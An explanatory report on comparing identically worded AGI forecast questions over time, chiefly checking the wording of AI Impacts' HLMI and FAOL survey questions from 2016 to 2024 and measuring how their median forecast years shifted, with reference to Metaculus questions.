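# Comparing identically worded AGI forecast questions across years

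## What a like-for-like comparison is and what it is meant to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. Since 2016, AI researchers and users of public forecasting sites have repeatedly predicted when it will arrive. The predicted dates have moved closer, by some accounts by decades. But a forecast date can move either because forecasters changed their minds or because someone changed the question.

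Suppose five engineers have settled views about when two machines will exist. The first could do any job that people do at a desk, and the engineers expect it in 2034, 2037, 2040, 2052 and 2070. The second could also do physical jobs, such as fixing a boiler or nursing a patient, and they expect it in 2041, 2046, 2050, 2064 and 2085. In 2020 a pollster asks the five when AI will be able to do "any human job" and publishes the median answer, 2050. In 2024 a different pollster asks the same five when AI will be able to do "any desk job" and publishes the median answer, 2040. A journalist puts both polls on one chart and reports that experts now expect AGI ten years sooner. Both polls are sound, and none of the engineers has changed their mind. The journalist has mistaken the difference between answers to two different questions for a change in forecasts.

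The journalist's chart is a mixed series, which combines forecasts made over time in answer to differently worded questions. A like-for-like comparison uses only answers given at different dates to an identically worded question. If the first pollster had asked the old question again in 2024, the answer would have been 2050 again, correctly showing no shift. A mixed series can also hide a real shift. If the engineers had moved their dates ten years earlier but the second pollster had asked a harder question, the chart might have shown a flat line.

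The comparison measures only how far the forecast dates have moved when the question's wording stays the same. It cannot show whether those dates are accurate.

### What AGI refers to, and what a forecast year is

AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats it as a family of related concepts and lists eight. OpenAI's founding charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work. Another definition requires the mental versatility of a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory, and its proponents score GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. A third, "transformative AI", requires a change in society as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could easily meet the first of these definitions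 years before the last.

Some definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do, and others what happens once people use it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right. People even disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent of 103 researchers thought it did in an online poll Cybernews ran in October 2026. The percentage is rough with so few respondents, but a clearly defined milestone would be unlikely to produce a result like that.

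The best evidence that a definition can change a forecast date comes from a single survey. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, which it calls full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts the year with a 50% chance at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the respondents came from the same pool and answered in the same two weeks. Anyone who treated the two dates as answers to the same question could mistake the gap for a change of opinion.

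Surveys can also use the same label for different things. In the AI Impacts surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sets a much lower bar, using the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues, whose text language models drafted and the researchers then checked, give the AI Impacts meaning correctly in their summary, but their methods chapter attaches the Müller and Bostrom wording to the AI Impacts results.

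A median forecast year is the year by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that something will have happened. For example, the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 percent chance of it by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The median year is 2034, but this is not a prediction that AGI will arrive that year, because the post also gives a 25 percent chance that it will arrive after 2045 or never. The post forecasts adoption separately, with even odds that fewer than ten years will pass between AI that could do those jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

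A group forecast combines many such individual forecasts, and there is more than one way to combine them. In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them name the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the other half give the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts averages the curves to get its aggregate forecast, then reads off the year in which that average reaches 50 percent. If three respondents put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80, 50 and 20 percent, the average is 50 percent, so the headline year is 2040.

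The forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, says its community prediction is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A "median year" in a news story may therefore be either the year when an averaged probability curve reaches 50% or the median of individual forecasts. The two methods could produce different years from the same people's forecasts.

### Surveys, platforms and resolution criteria

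In a researcher survey, organisers send a questionnaire to people chosen for their expertise. The respondents answer once, and nobody grades their answers afterwards. Each round records opinions at one point in time, so a second round is needed to see whether they have changed.

On a forecasting platform, anyone with an account can enter a forecast, revise it as often as they like until the question closes, and receive a score once the outcome is clear. This produces a continuous record that can be checked for any date after the question opened. Metaculus distinguishes itself both from opinion polls, which often have no right answer, and from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome. Its users state probabilities or, for questions about timing, a spread of dates.

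Scoring needs a rule for deciding what happened, and that rule is what forecasters call the resolution criteria: the written conditions that decide when a question counts as answered, and how. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. The text of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of one of the site's best-known questions, shows how specific they can get. Its writer grants that AGI is hard to define and so lists four tests that a single system must pass:

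- It must hold its own in a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win a contest award called the Loebner Silver Prize.
- It must score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret.
- It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
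- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

People who disagree about whether this list captures general intelligence can still agree on whether a system meets its criteria. AI Impacts defines HLMI in a few sentences, without such a list, because nobody will ever have to rule on whether a survey answer came true.

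This difference affects what counts as "the wording". For a survey, it is the paragraph that respondents read. On Metaculus, the resolution criteria override the background text on the same page, so editing the criteria can change the question even if its title stays the same. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changes after a question opens, and editors typically note any on the page. But administrators sometimes clarify open questions, so an unchanged title is weak evidence that the question itself is unchanged.

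### The two bodies of evidence

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI since 2016. The respondents are researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The first two rounds were nearly six years apart, so there is no survey data between 2016 and 2022.

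Three long-running Metaculus questions are relevant here. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) opened on 1 December 2016 and is about whether machines will match human experts in a set examination before 2040. Some 2,800 people had forecast on it by late 2025. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) followed on 18 January 2020 and uses the four tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened on 23 August 2020 with harder tests, including a robotics task. The last two have drawn about 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters, and their forecast dates differ because their definitions do. On a single day in autumn 2025, the community expected the weakly general system in October 2027 and the general one in June 2033.

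The two better-known questions opened during 2020, so neither can show what Metaculus forecasters believed in, say, 2018. Only the parity question was open then, but forecasters answer it with a probability, whereas they answer the other two with a year.

### The task in order

A like-for-like comparison takes five steps.

1. Find a question that people have answered more than once. One-off polls drop out here, however large they were.
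2. Check the text at each date, including the definitions and, on a platform, the resolution criteria. This step alone would have stopped the journalist with the two polls of engineers.
3. Extract the same statistic at each date. A 50 percent year from an averaged curve belongs with another 50 percent year that somebody calculated in the same way, and never with the middle answer of a crowd.
4. Calculate the change. For most of the questions this is a subtraction of one year from another, and for the parity question it is a difference in percentage points.
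5. Ask what else changed. AI Impacts drew its 2023 respondents from a wider set of publication venues than in 2022, and Metaculus users come and go between one reading and the next. Identical wording does nothing about either.

The subtraction gives the calendar shift, which is the change in the forecast year. A forecast that moves from 2050 to 2040 has shifted ten years earlier. News stories often report the years remaining instead. When a forecast moves earlier, the years remaining fall by more than the calendar shift, because time has also passed between the two forecasts. If a group forecasts the year Y₁ at time t₁ and the year Y₂ at time t₂, the calendar shift is Y₂ − Y₁, while the years remaining change by (Y₂ − Y₁) − (t₂ − t₁).

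The change in years remaining can differ greatly from the change in the forecast year. Portfolio reports that the researchers' horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, a fall of 27 years, while the forecast year moved 19 years earlier. The other eight years are the time between the two surveys, which would have passed even if no researcher had changed an answer. The forecast year can also move while the years remaining stay the same. Sarma and colleagues cite an older finding, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI some 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Each new survey of such a group would give a later date.

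## Checking the wording of the repeated researcher surveys

AI Impacts presents the rounds of its survey as one repeated questionnaire, but its account of the second round lacks a full list of changes. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts writes that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and that a list of the small number of changes is "forthcoming". If the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was among those changed, any comparison of its 2016 and 2022 results combines answers to differently worded questions.

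The printed HLMI definition is the same, word for word, in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Some details around the definition are less certain, and the 2024 wording is harder to confirm.

### What has to match

Respondents react to more than a definition, so five things have to be the same before two survey questions count as the same question.

- The definition. "Most tasks" and "every task" could be decades apart.
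- The stated assumptions. A forecast that assumes there will be no world war is a different forecast from one that allows for it.
- The answer format. Researchers who supply probabilities for set years expect the same event later than researchers who supply years for set probabilities.
- The years or probabilities on offer. If the furthest year on offer is 40 years away, some people may take that as a hint about the range of sensible answers. Analysts also fit a curve through each person's three points, so moving a point can move the curve.
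- The questions just before it. Someone who has just thought hard about automating surgery may answer a question about all jobs differently.

Two rounds have identical questions if all five match. They are nearly identical if the definition and the answer options match but something smaller differs or lacks direct confirmation. If the evidence for either round is only a paraphrase or a general assurance, the comparison is unverified.

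### The HLMI question, phrase by phrase

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) contains the definition as respondents read it. In order, its phrases are:

- "Say we have 'high-level machine intelligence' when unaided machines". A surgeon working with an AI assistant does not count, however good the pair are. "Machines" is plural, so a thousand specialised systems would do as well as one general system. The Metaculus question with the four tests is stricter here, because a single system has to pass them all.
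- "can accomplish every task". One exception is enough to delay HLMI. Nothing limits the phrase to desk work, so it covers folding laundry and wiring a house. It does not explain what a task is, or whether unpaid activities count.
- "better and more cheaply". Both conditions apply. A robot that is exactly as good as a plumber fails, and so does a superb robot plumber that costs ten times as much per job.
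- "than human workers". The text leaves open whether machines must beat the average worker or the best one. Some of the survey's questions about single tasks are more precise: the one on laundry names the median clothing store employee, and the one on the board game Go names the best players.
- "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The example in the text is being accepted as a jury member. Without this sentence HLMI might never arrive, since a law could always reserve some role for people. Respondents have to decide for themselves how far the exception goes, for instance whether it covers a patient's preference for a human nurse.
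- "Think feasibility, not adoption". Machines need not have replaced anybody. If every shop still employed sales staff out of habit, HLMI could already be here.

The definition is followed by an instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents therefore set aside wars or disasters that would halt research, which probably makes their dates earlier. The instruction leaves unclear whether a government ban on large AI projects would count as a disruption.

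Published versions of the definition are often shorter than this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the first round, gives only the part about unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The 2016 questionnaire also included the jury exception and the feasibility sentence, so a reader who compared that paper with the 2023 results page would wrongly conclude that AI Impacts had added them later. Wording also differs between write-ups of the same round. The 2023 results page has "Say we have", while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, has "is achieved when". Differences between two write-ups are therefore weak evidence that the questionnaires differed.

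The record is incomplete for only one part of the HLMI question, the assumption about undisrupted science. AI Impacts prints it directly below the definition on the 2023 page and attaches it to the forecasts on the 2022 page. The 2017 paper and the 2016 results page give the definition without it. But on the 2022 page, AI Impacts lists the 2016 and 2022 forecasts side by side and then notes that "these estimates" depend on the assumption. This suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that the 2016 question included it too.

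### The FAOL question and the steps before it

Respondents reach the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) by a longer route. They first read a definition for a single job. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The jury exception and the feasibility sentence come next, with "occupations" in place of "tasks". Respondents then make their forecasts in three steps:

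1. They forecast when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.
2. They think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to go, and forecast that one too.
3. They forecast full automation of labor itself, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". The text then spells this out: whatever the job, it must be possible to build machines that do it better and at lower cost than people.

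As a result, respondents reach the final question just after thinking of the job they consider hardest to automate. In 2023, the largest group of these jobs (91 answers) was in computing and mathematics, which is close to the respondents' own work.

Grace and colleagues also note that only the HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. Someone answering the FAOL question could reasonably allow for a war that sets research back by decades. Grace and colleagues suggest that this difference and the sequence of job questions may help explain why researchers expect FAOL so much later than HLMI, but they say they do not know the cause.

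A smaller difference, by contrast, makes FAOL the easier condition if the questions are read literally. FAOL requires only that machines "could be built", while respondents give the chance of HLMI "existing", which seems to require that the machines have actually been built. Respondents still expect FAOL much later than HLMI.

These differences don't affect comparisons between FAOL forecasts as long as the steps stay the same, which they did through the first three rounds. The 2016 results page lists the same four occupations, question about the last occupation to be automated, and final question as the journal paper on the later rounds.

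### Who answers which question

To cover more topics in about 15 minutes, AI Impacts puts most questions to a random subset of respondents, so no one sees the whole questionnaire. Each person is asked about either HLMI or FAOL, not both. In 2023, the analysts had 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. In 2022, they had 461 and 202. In 2016, they had 259 and 97 before removing invalid answers. About seven in ten answers in each survey concerned HLMI.

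The surveys randomly assign respondents the HLMI or FAOL question, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A large gap between their answers therefore suggests that the questions caused it, rather than differences between the respondents.

AI Impacts also randomly splits respondents evenly between two answer formats, which it calls the fixed-probabilities framing (set chances of 10, 50 and 90 percent) and the fixed-years framing (set periods of 10, 20 and 40 years). Each person keeps the same framing throughout the survey to avoid confusion. Of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023, 875 had the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 had the fixed-years framing.

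The even split between the two framings also has to stay constant, because AI Impacts combines both groups' answers into one aggregate forecast. If three-quarters of respondents had received the fixed-years framing in one round, the combined date would have been later even if no researcher had changed their mind. The split between HLMI and FAOL matters less, since AI Impacts reports those forecasts separately.

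The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except that people who had taken part in 2016, or in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, got the questions they had answered before. This let AI Impacts compare the same people's answers over time. These returning participants also got slightly longer surveys. The exception should do little harm to the wording comparison, because their questions were originally assigned at random.

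In the fixed-years framing, most of the survey's timing questions, including those about occupations and FAOL, offer 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question has 40 instead of 50. AI Impacts reports that the 40 was a typing error in the 2016 survey. The team knowingly kept it in later rounds so that the answers would remain comparable. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 years as 10, 25 and 50. That looks like an error in their paper, because the 2016 results page shows answers for 10 and 20 years, and both that page and the later journal paper describe the mistaken 40.

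### What AI Impacts changed

The wording of several printed questions changed between 2016 and 2022. A question about hardware began with how far computing costs had fallen over "the last 10 years" in 2016, and over "the last n years" in 2022. Two task descriptions changed because AI had advanced. In the first, some Atari games that "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, a type of game-playing AI, became games that "initially posed problems". The second originally said that Neural Turing Machines, which give a neural network a memory, had not managed to sort long lists of numbers. The later version says this only of the original Neural Turing Machines.

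An answer option may also have changed. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the risks of advanced AI and rate the importance of the problem it identifies. One option appears as "an important problem" in the 2017 paper and "a very important problem" on the 2022 page, although the paper may have shortened the label.

These edits fit the explanation in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methods that Katja Grace published in October 2025. She writes that the team has used almost entirely identical questions every year, apart from new questions and minor edits to keep task descriptions accurate. The HLMI definition mentions no particular system, date or state of the art, so nothing in it needed updating.

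AI Impacts has added more questions than it has edited. The 2022 survey had two new questions about human extinction. In 2023 the team added a third version with a 100-year limit, seven new tasks, and questions on topics such as misinformation. It also added an example to its description of AI safety research, but showed the new version to only half the respondents. The two halves gave much the same answers, so the team combined them. Splitting respondents is a good way to change a repeated question, because researchers can compare the old and new wordings within a single round.

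New questions can affect the answers to old ones if respondents see the new ones first. The 2016 survey opened with the timing questions. AI Impacts exported its 2022 question list from the survey software without the page breaks or the flow, so the list alone does not show what respondents saw before the HLMI question. For 2023, AI Impacts reports "some changes to the order and flow of the questions". According to Grace's FAQ, half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks from AI at the second step, and the first mention of extinction came at the third. Her account is consistent with the timing question still coming first, in which case the new questions could not have influenced the answers to it.

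In the table below, "not printed" means that neither the paper nor the results page for that round includes the item. The item may still have been in the questionnaire.

| Item | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI definition | Full text | Same words | Same words | Paraphrase only |
| HLMI assumes undisrupted science | Not printed, but implied | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10, 50, 90% | Same | Same | Not confirmed |
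| HLMI, fixed years | 10, 20, 40 | Same | Same | Not confirmed |
| FAOL definition | Final part printed | Same words | Same words | Paraphrase only |
| Steps before FAOL | Four occupations, then one of the last to go | Same | Same | Not confirmed |
| FAOL, fixed years | 10, 20, 50 | Same | Same | Not confirmed |
| Split between framings | Half and half | Same | Same | Not confirmed |
| Order of questions | Timing first | Not printed | Some changes | Not confirmed |
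| Changes elsewhere | Starting point | Hardware question, two task descriptions, new extinction questions | New tasks, new risk questions, one new example | Not confirmed |

### The 2024 round

The evidence for identical wording in 2024 comes from secondary reports and a general statement by Grace, not from the questionnaire or the paper that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio, writing in Hungarian, describes HLMI as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the other milestone as the point when every occupation can be automated. Both descriptions match the earlier definitions, but the one for HLMI omits "unaided", the jury exception and the feasibility sentence. A news summary would probably omit these whether or not the questionnaire did. Portfolio also lists the HLMI forecasts from all four rounds as a single series, which shows how its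 journalists read the results but does not verify the wording. A Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, covers the survey's extinction result but does not discuss HLMI.

Grace's statement is better evidence. She had already run the 2024 survey when she wrote that the questions were almost entirely identical every year, and she named the kinds of exception. She would probably have mentioned a change to the survey's best-known definition. Portfolio also reports that the extinction question came in three versions in 2024, as it had in 2023, which suggests that the team reused the 2023 questionnaire. The team had also deliberately kept a typing error so that results would stay comparable, so it is unlikely to have rewritten the definition. The wording was probably the same, but AI Impacts also used "almost entirely identical"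 to describe rounds in which some questions changed.

### Verdict for each pair of years

The verdicts are the same for HLMI and FAOL.

- 2016 and 2022: nearly identical. The HLMI definition and the answer options match exactly. The 2016 write-ups do not print the assumption about undisrupted science, and they give only the final part of the FAOL definition.
- 2022 and 2023: nearly identical. The definitions, assumptions and answer options all match, but AI Impacts changed the order of some questions.
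- 2016 and 2023: nearly identical, with both of those reservations.
- 2016 and 2024: unverified.
- 2022 and 2024: unverified.
- 2023 and 2024: unverified, although this is the pair for which a change of wording seems least likely, because the surveys were only 14 months apart and shared the three-version extinction question.

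## Measuring the shift in the researcher surveys

Between 2016 and December 2024, the year by which AI researchers saw a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Most of that shift happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL) first moved 26 years later, but ended the period about 40 years earlier than they began. Because the 2024 wording is unverified, the best-supported figures are the shifts from 2016 to 2023, which were 14 years earlier for HLMI and about 22 years earlier for FAOL.

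### How the aggregate forecast is built

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three answers. The resulting curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100 percent, quickly for some people and very slowly for others. The headline year is when the average of all the respondents' curves reaches 50 percent, which can differ from what a typical respondent said.

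Three invented respondents, Ines, Tomas and Ruth, answer an invented survey in 2020. Ines and Tomas get the fixed-probabilities framing. Ines puts the chance of HLMI at 10 percent within 3 years, 50 percent within 10 and 90 percent within 23. For the same probabilities, Tomas answers 10, 30 and 70 years. Ruth gets the fixed-years framing and puts the chance at 1 percent within 10 years, 4 percent within 20 and 14 percent within 40.

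To keep the arithmetic short, all three sets of answers lie (within rounding) on gamma curves of the same shape. The chance that HLMI has arrived t years after the survey is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s)

where s is the scale: 6 for Ines, 18 for Tomas and 60 for Ruth. Real respondents' curves differ in shape as well, and their three points seldom lie exactly on any curve, so the analyst has to settle for the closest fit.

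| Years after the survey | Ines | Tomas | Ruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 1% | 21% |
| 20 | 85% | 31% | 4% | 40% |
| 28 | 95% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| 35 | 98% | 58% | 12% | 56% |

The average reaches 50 percent after about 28 years, so the headline year is 2048. Tomas, the middle respondent, said 2050. Averaging the three people's own 50 percent years would give 2067, because Ruth's curve does not reach 50 percent until about 2121. That year comes only from the curve, since Ruth never mentioned any year beyond 2060.

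Some respondents affect the headline year more than others. If Ruth moves her 50 percent year 40 years earlier, the headline year moves only 3 years earlier. If Tomas moves his 10 years earlier, it moves 6 years earlier. A shift in the headline year therefore mostly reflects changes by people whose dates were already fairly close to it, and a firm sceptic can change their date a lot with little effect.

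The analysts also have to clean the answers first. Some respondents write "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years in 2023 and as the largest number anybody else had given in 2022. Either way, such an answer adds almost nothing to the average in any year that matters. Others type "2033" when the question asks for a number of years, and the analysts convert this to 10. They discard incomplete answers and those in which the chance of HLMI falls over time, which is impossible. These rules removed roughly 8 percent of the answers to timing questions in 2023 and 4 percent in 2022.

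### The HLMI series

The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio, and the earlier ones from AI Impacts and from Grace and colleagues. The 2016 count includes answers that the analysts later removed.

| Round | HLMI answers | Year with 10% chance | Year with 50% chance | Change in the 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2059, later revised to 2060 | 2 years earlier |
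| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 12 years earlier |
| December 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 2042 | 5 years earlier |

The three steps add up to a 19-year shift. The first took about six years, and the second and third took about fourteen months each. Researchers' forecasts hardly moved during the first step, which covers most of the period in which they are supposed to have been shortening.

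AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2022 round that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. That figure is the change in the number of years remaining, and six of the eight years had passed between the surveys.

The size of the shift also depends on which probability is compared. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50 percent year moved 14 years earlier, but the 10 percent year moved 2 years later, from 2025 to 2027. The average curve became steeper, taking 20 years to climb from 10 to 50 percent in 2023, compared with 36 in 2016. The researchers surveyed in 2023 saw about the same small chance of HLMI arriving very early, but a much larger chance of it arriving by the middle of the century.

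The December 2024 survey is the least documented of the four. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10 percent), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio does not report how many of them answered the HLMI question. If about 62 percent did, as in 2022 and 2023, the number would be around 975.

### Why some accounts give 13 years instead of 12

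Grace and colleagues report that the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, one year more than the table shows. Their 2023 value is the same, but they put the 2022 value at 2060. They explain in a footnote to the preprint that small code changes and better data cleaning had slightly shifted the 2022 aggregate since its first publication.

The 13-year figure is the better measure of that one step, because the same team produced both endpoints with the same methods. The total shift since 2016 is 19 years with either 2022 value. The steps are 2, 12 and 5 years in the original series and 1, 13 and 5 in the revised one. Adding the original 2-year step to the revised 13-year step and the final 5 gives 20 years, which is wrong because it counts one year twice.

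AI Impacts also reanalyzed the 2023 data, publishing *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in December 2024, a post by Ben Weinstein-Raun with new charts and a newly open-source codebase. The headline dates in later publications are unchanged. Grace and colleagues' October 2025 journal paper has the same 50 percent years as their January 2024 preprint (2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL) and the same 10 percent years. Portfolio's September 2026 list also has 2047.

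This is only weak evidence that the reanalysis made no difference, because Portfolio's list may simply repeat each round's figure as first published. For 2022, it gives the original value of 2059 rather than the revised one. If AI Impacts analysed the 2024 answers with new code and compared them with an old figure for 2023, some of the five-year shift between those rounds could come from the change in code. The one documented revision of this kind moved the aggregate by about a year, so the code is unlikely to account for all five years.

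### How much of the shift could be chance

A different random sample of researchers would have produced a somewhat different headline year. Grace and colleagues draw 95 percent confidence bands around their average curves for 2022 and 2023. The 2023 band is narrower because almost four times as many answers give a more precise estimate of the average. As they point out, this does not mean that researchers had come to agree, and individual forecasts remained very far apart.

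The published numerical intervals cover only the change between 2022 and 2023, and only respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing. The test used, Yuen's test, compares trimmed means, which are averages calculated after setting aside the highest and lowest answers. An ordinary average would be useless here because a single "never", recorded as 100 million years, would outweigh all the other answers.

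On this measure, the forecast wait for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. Subtracting the fourteen months between the surveys means the forecast date moved about 11 years earlier, with an interval of roughly 6 to 16 years. Even the low end is well above zero, so chance differences in who answered are unlikely to explain the shift.

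No such interval exists for the other two steps. A crude substitute is to assume that opinions were about equally spread out in every round and scale the published interval by the number of answers. The HLMI interval for 2022 to 2023 extends about 5 years to either side of its centre. With the smaller samples of 2016 and 2022, it would extend about 7 years, which makes the first step of 1 or 2 years indistinguishable from no change. For 2023 to 2024, it would extend about 4 years, so the last step of 5 years is probably real, though the margin is small. This calculation gives only an idea of scale, because the spread comes from one framing and from trimmed means, whereas the headline years come from averaged curves for both framings.

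### The FAOL series

Grace and colleagues give two values for the 2016 forecast of full automation of labor, 2138 in a table and 2136 in the text. The table below uses 2138. The 2022 forecast has only one value because AI Impacts had not yet analysed the answers to this question when it first published the 2022 results.

| Round | FAOL answers | Year with 10% chance | Year with 50% chance | Change in the 50% year |
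|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 | |
| 2022 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 | 26 years *later* |
| 2023 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |
| December 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | 2098 | 18 years earlier |

Overall, the forecast moved 40 years earlier, or 38 if the 2016 value was 2136. Starting the comparison in 2022 gives a shift of 66 years. The starting point matters much more here than it does for HLMI, because the 2022 forecast was a high point.

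Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved slightly earlier and the FAOL forecast moved much later. Random subsets of the same respondents answered the two questions, so a real change in researchers' views should have shown up in both. Noise is the likelier explanation, at least in part. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, before data cleaning. The published interval for the 2022 to 2023 change in FAOL is 13 to 62 years, with a central estimate of 37.5. The same crude scaling as before gives a margin of almost 40 years either way for 2016 to 2022, far more than the 26-year change. For 2023 to 2024, the margin is 18 or 19 years, about the same size as the change. Of the three FAOL changes, only the one between 2022 and 2023 is clearly larger than chance would produce.

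FAOL dates vary so widely because the average curve is nearly flat where it crosses 50 percent. In 2023 it took 79 years to rise from 10 to 50 percent, about half a percentage point a year. The HLMI curve took 20 years, or two points a year. If researchers became 5 percentage points more confident for every year on the curve, the HLMI date would move by two or three years and the FAOL date by ten or more. The 48-year shift in the FAOL date and the 13-year shift in the HLMI date therefore do not necessarily reflect very different changes in researchers' views.

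The forecast wait for FAOL fell by 39 percent, from 122 years in 2016 to 74 in 2024, while the wait for HLMI fell by 60 percent, from 45 years to 18. The forecast date for FAOL still moved earlier by about twice as many years as the date for HLMI (40 years against 19).

### The repeated questions on single tasks

The surveys also ask when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech in a noisy room or writing a bestselling novel. Thirty-two of these tasks appeared in both 2022 and 2023 with the same descriptions. According to Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. On average, the dates moved 1.0 year earlier.

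They report a standard error of 0.18 years for that average, but the usual formula gives 0.35 for a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks. Even with the larger figure, the average is nearly three standard errors from zero, so forecasts for the tasks as a group did move, but not by much.

Few of the tasks had forecasts that moved enough to detect a change individually. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the interval for the change in years remaining excludes zero for 7 of the 32 tasks, and all seven forecasts moved earlier. Once the fourteen months between the surveys are subtracted, the interval excludes zero for only one task, the bestselling novel.

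The same set of tests covers four occupations, the last occupation respondents expected to be automated, and the two broad milestones. In this table, a positive number means the expected wait was shorter in 2023 than in 2022.

| Milestone (fixed probabilities) | Fall in years remaining | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
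| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Bestselling novel | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation to be automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The big changes are all in milestones that researchers considered distant. This is partly arithmetic, since a forecast eight years away cannot move 13 years closer. But the 13-year shift came with only a one-year change in the same surveys' forecasts for specific abilities. Researchers mostly revised how long they expected it to take to get from the abilities they could picture to *all* of them.

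Over the longer period, the task forecasts seem to directly contradict the HLMI forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and find that 3 forecasts moved earlier and 15 later. They do not explain why they compare only 18 when the 2016 questionnaire contains all 32. Forecasts for three of the four occupations, all except AI researcher, were also later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

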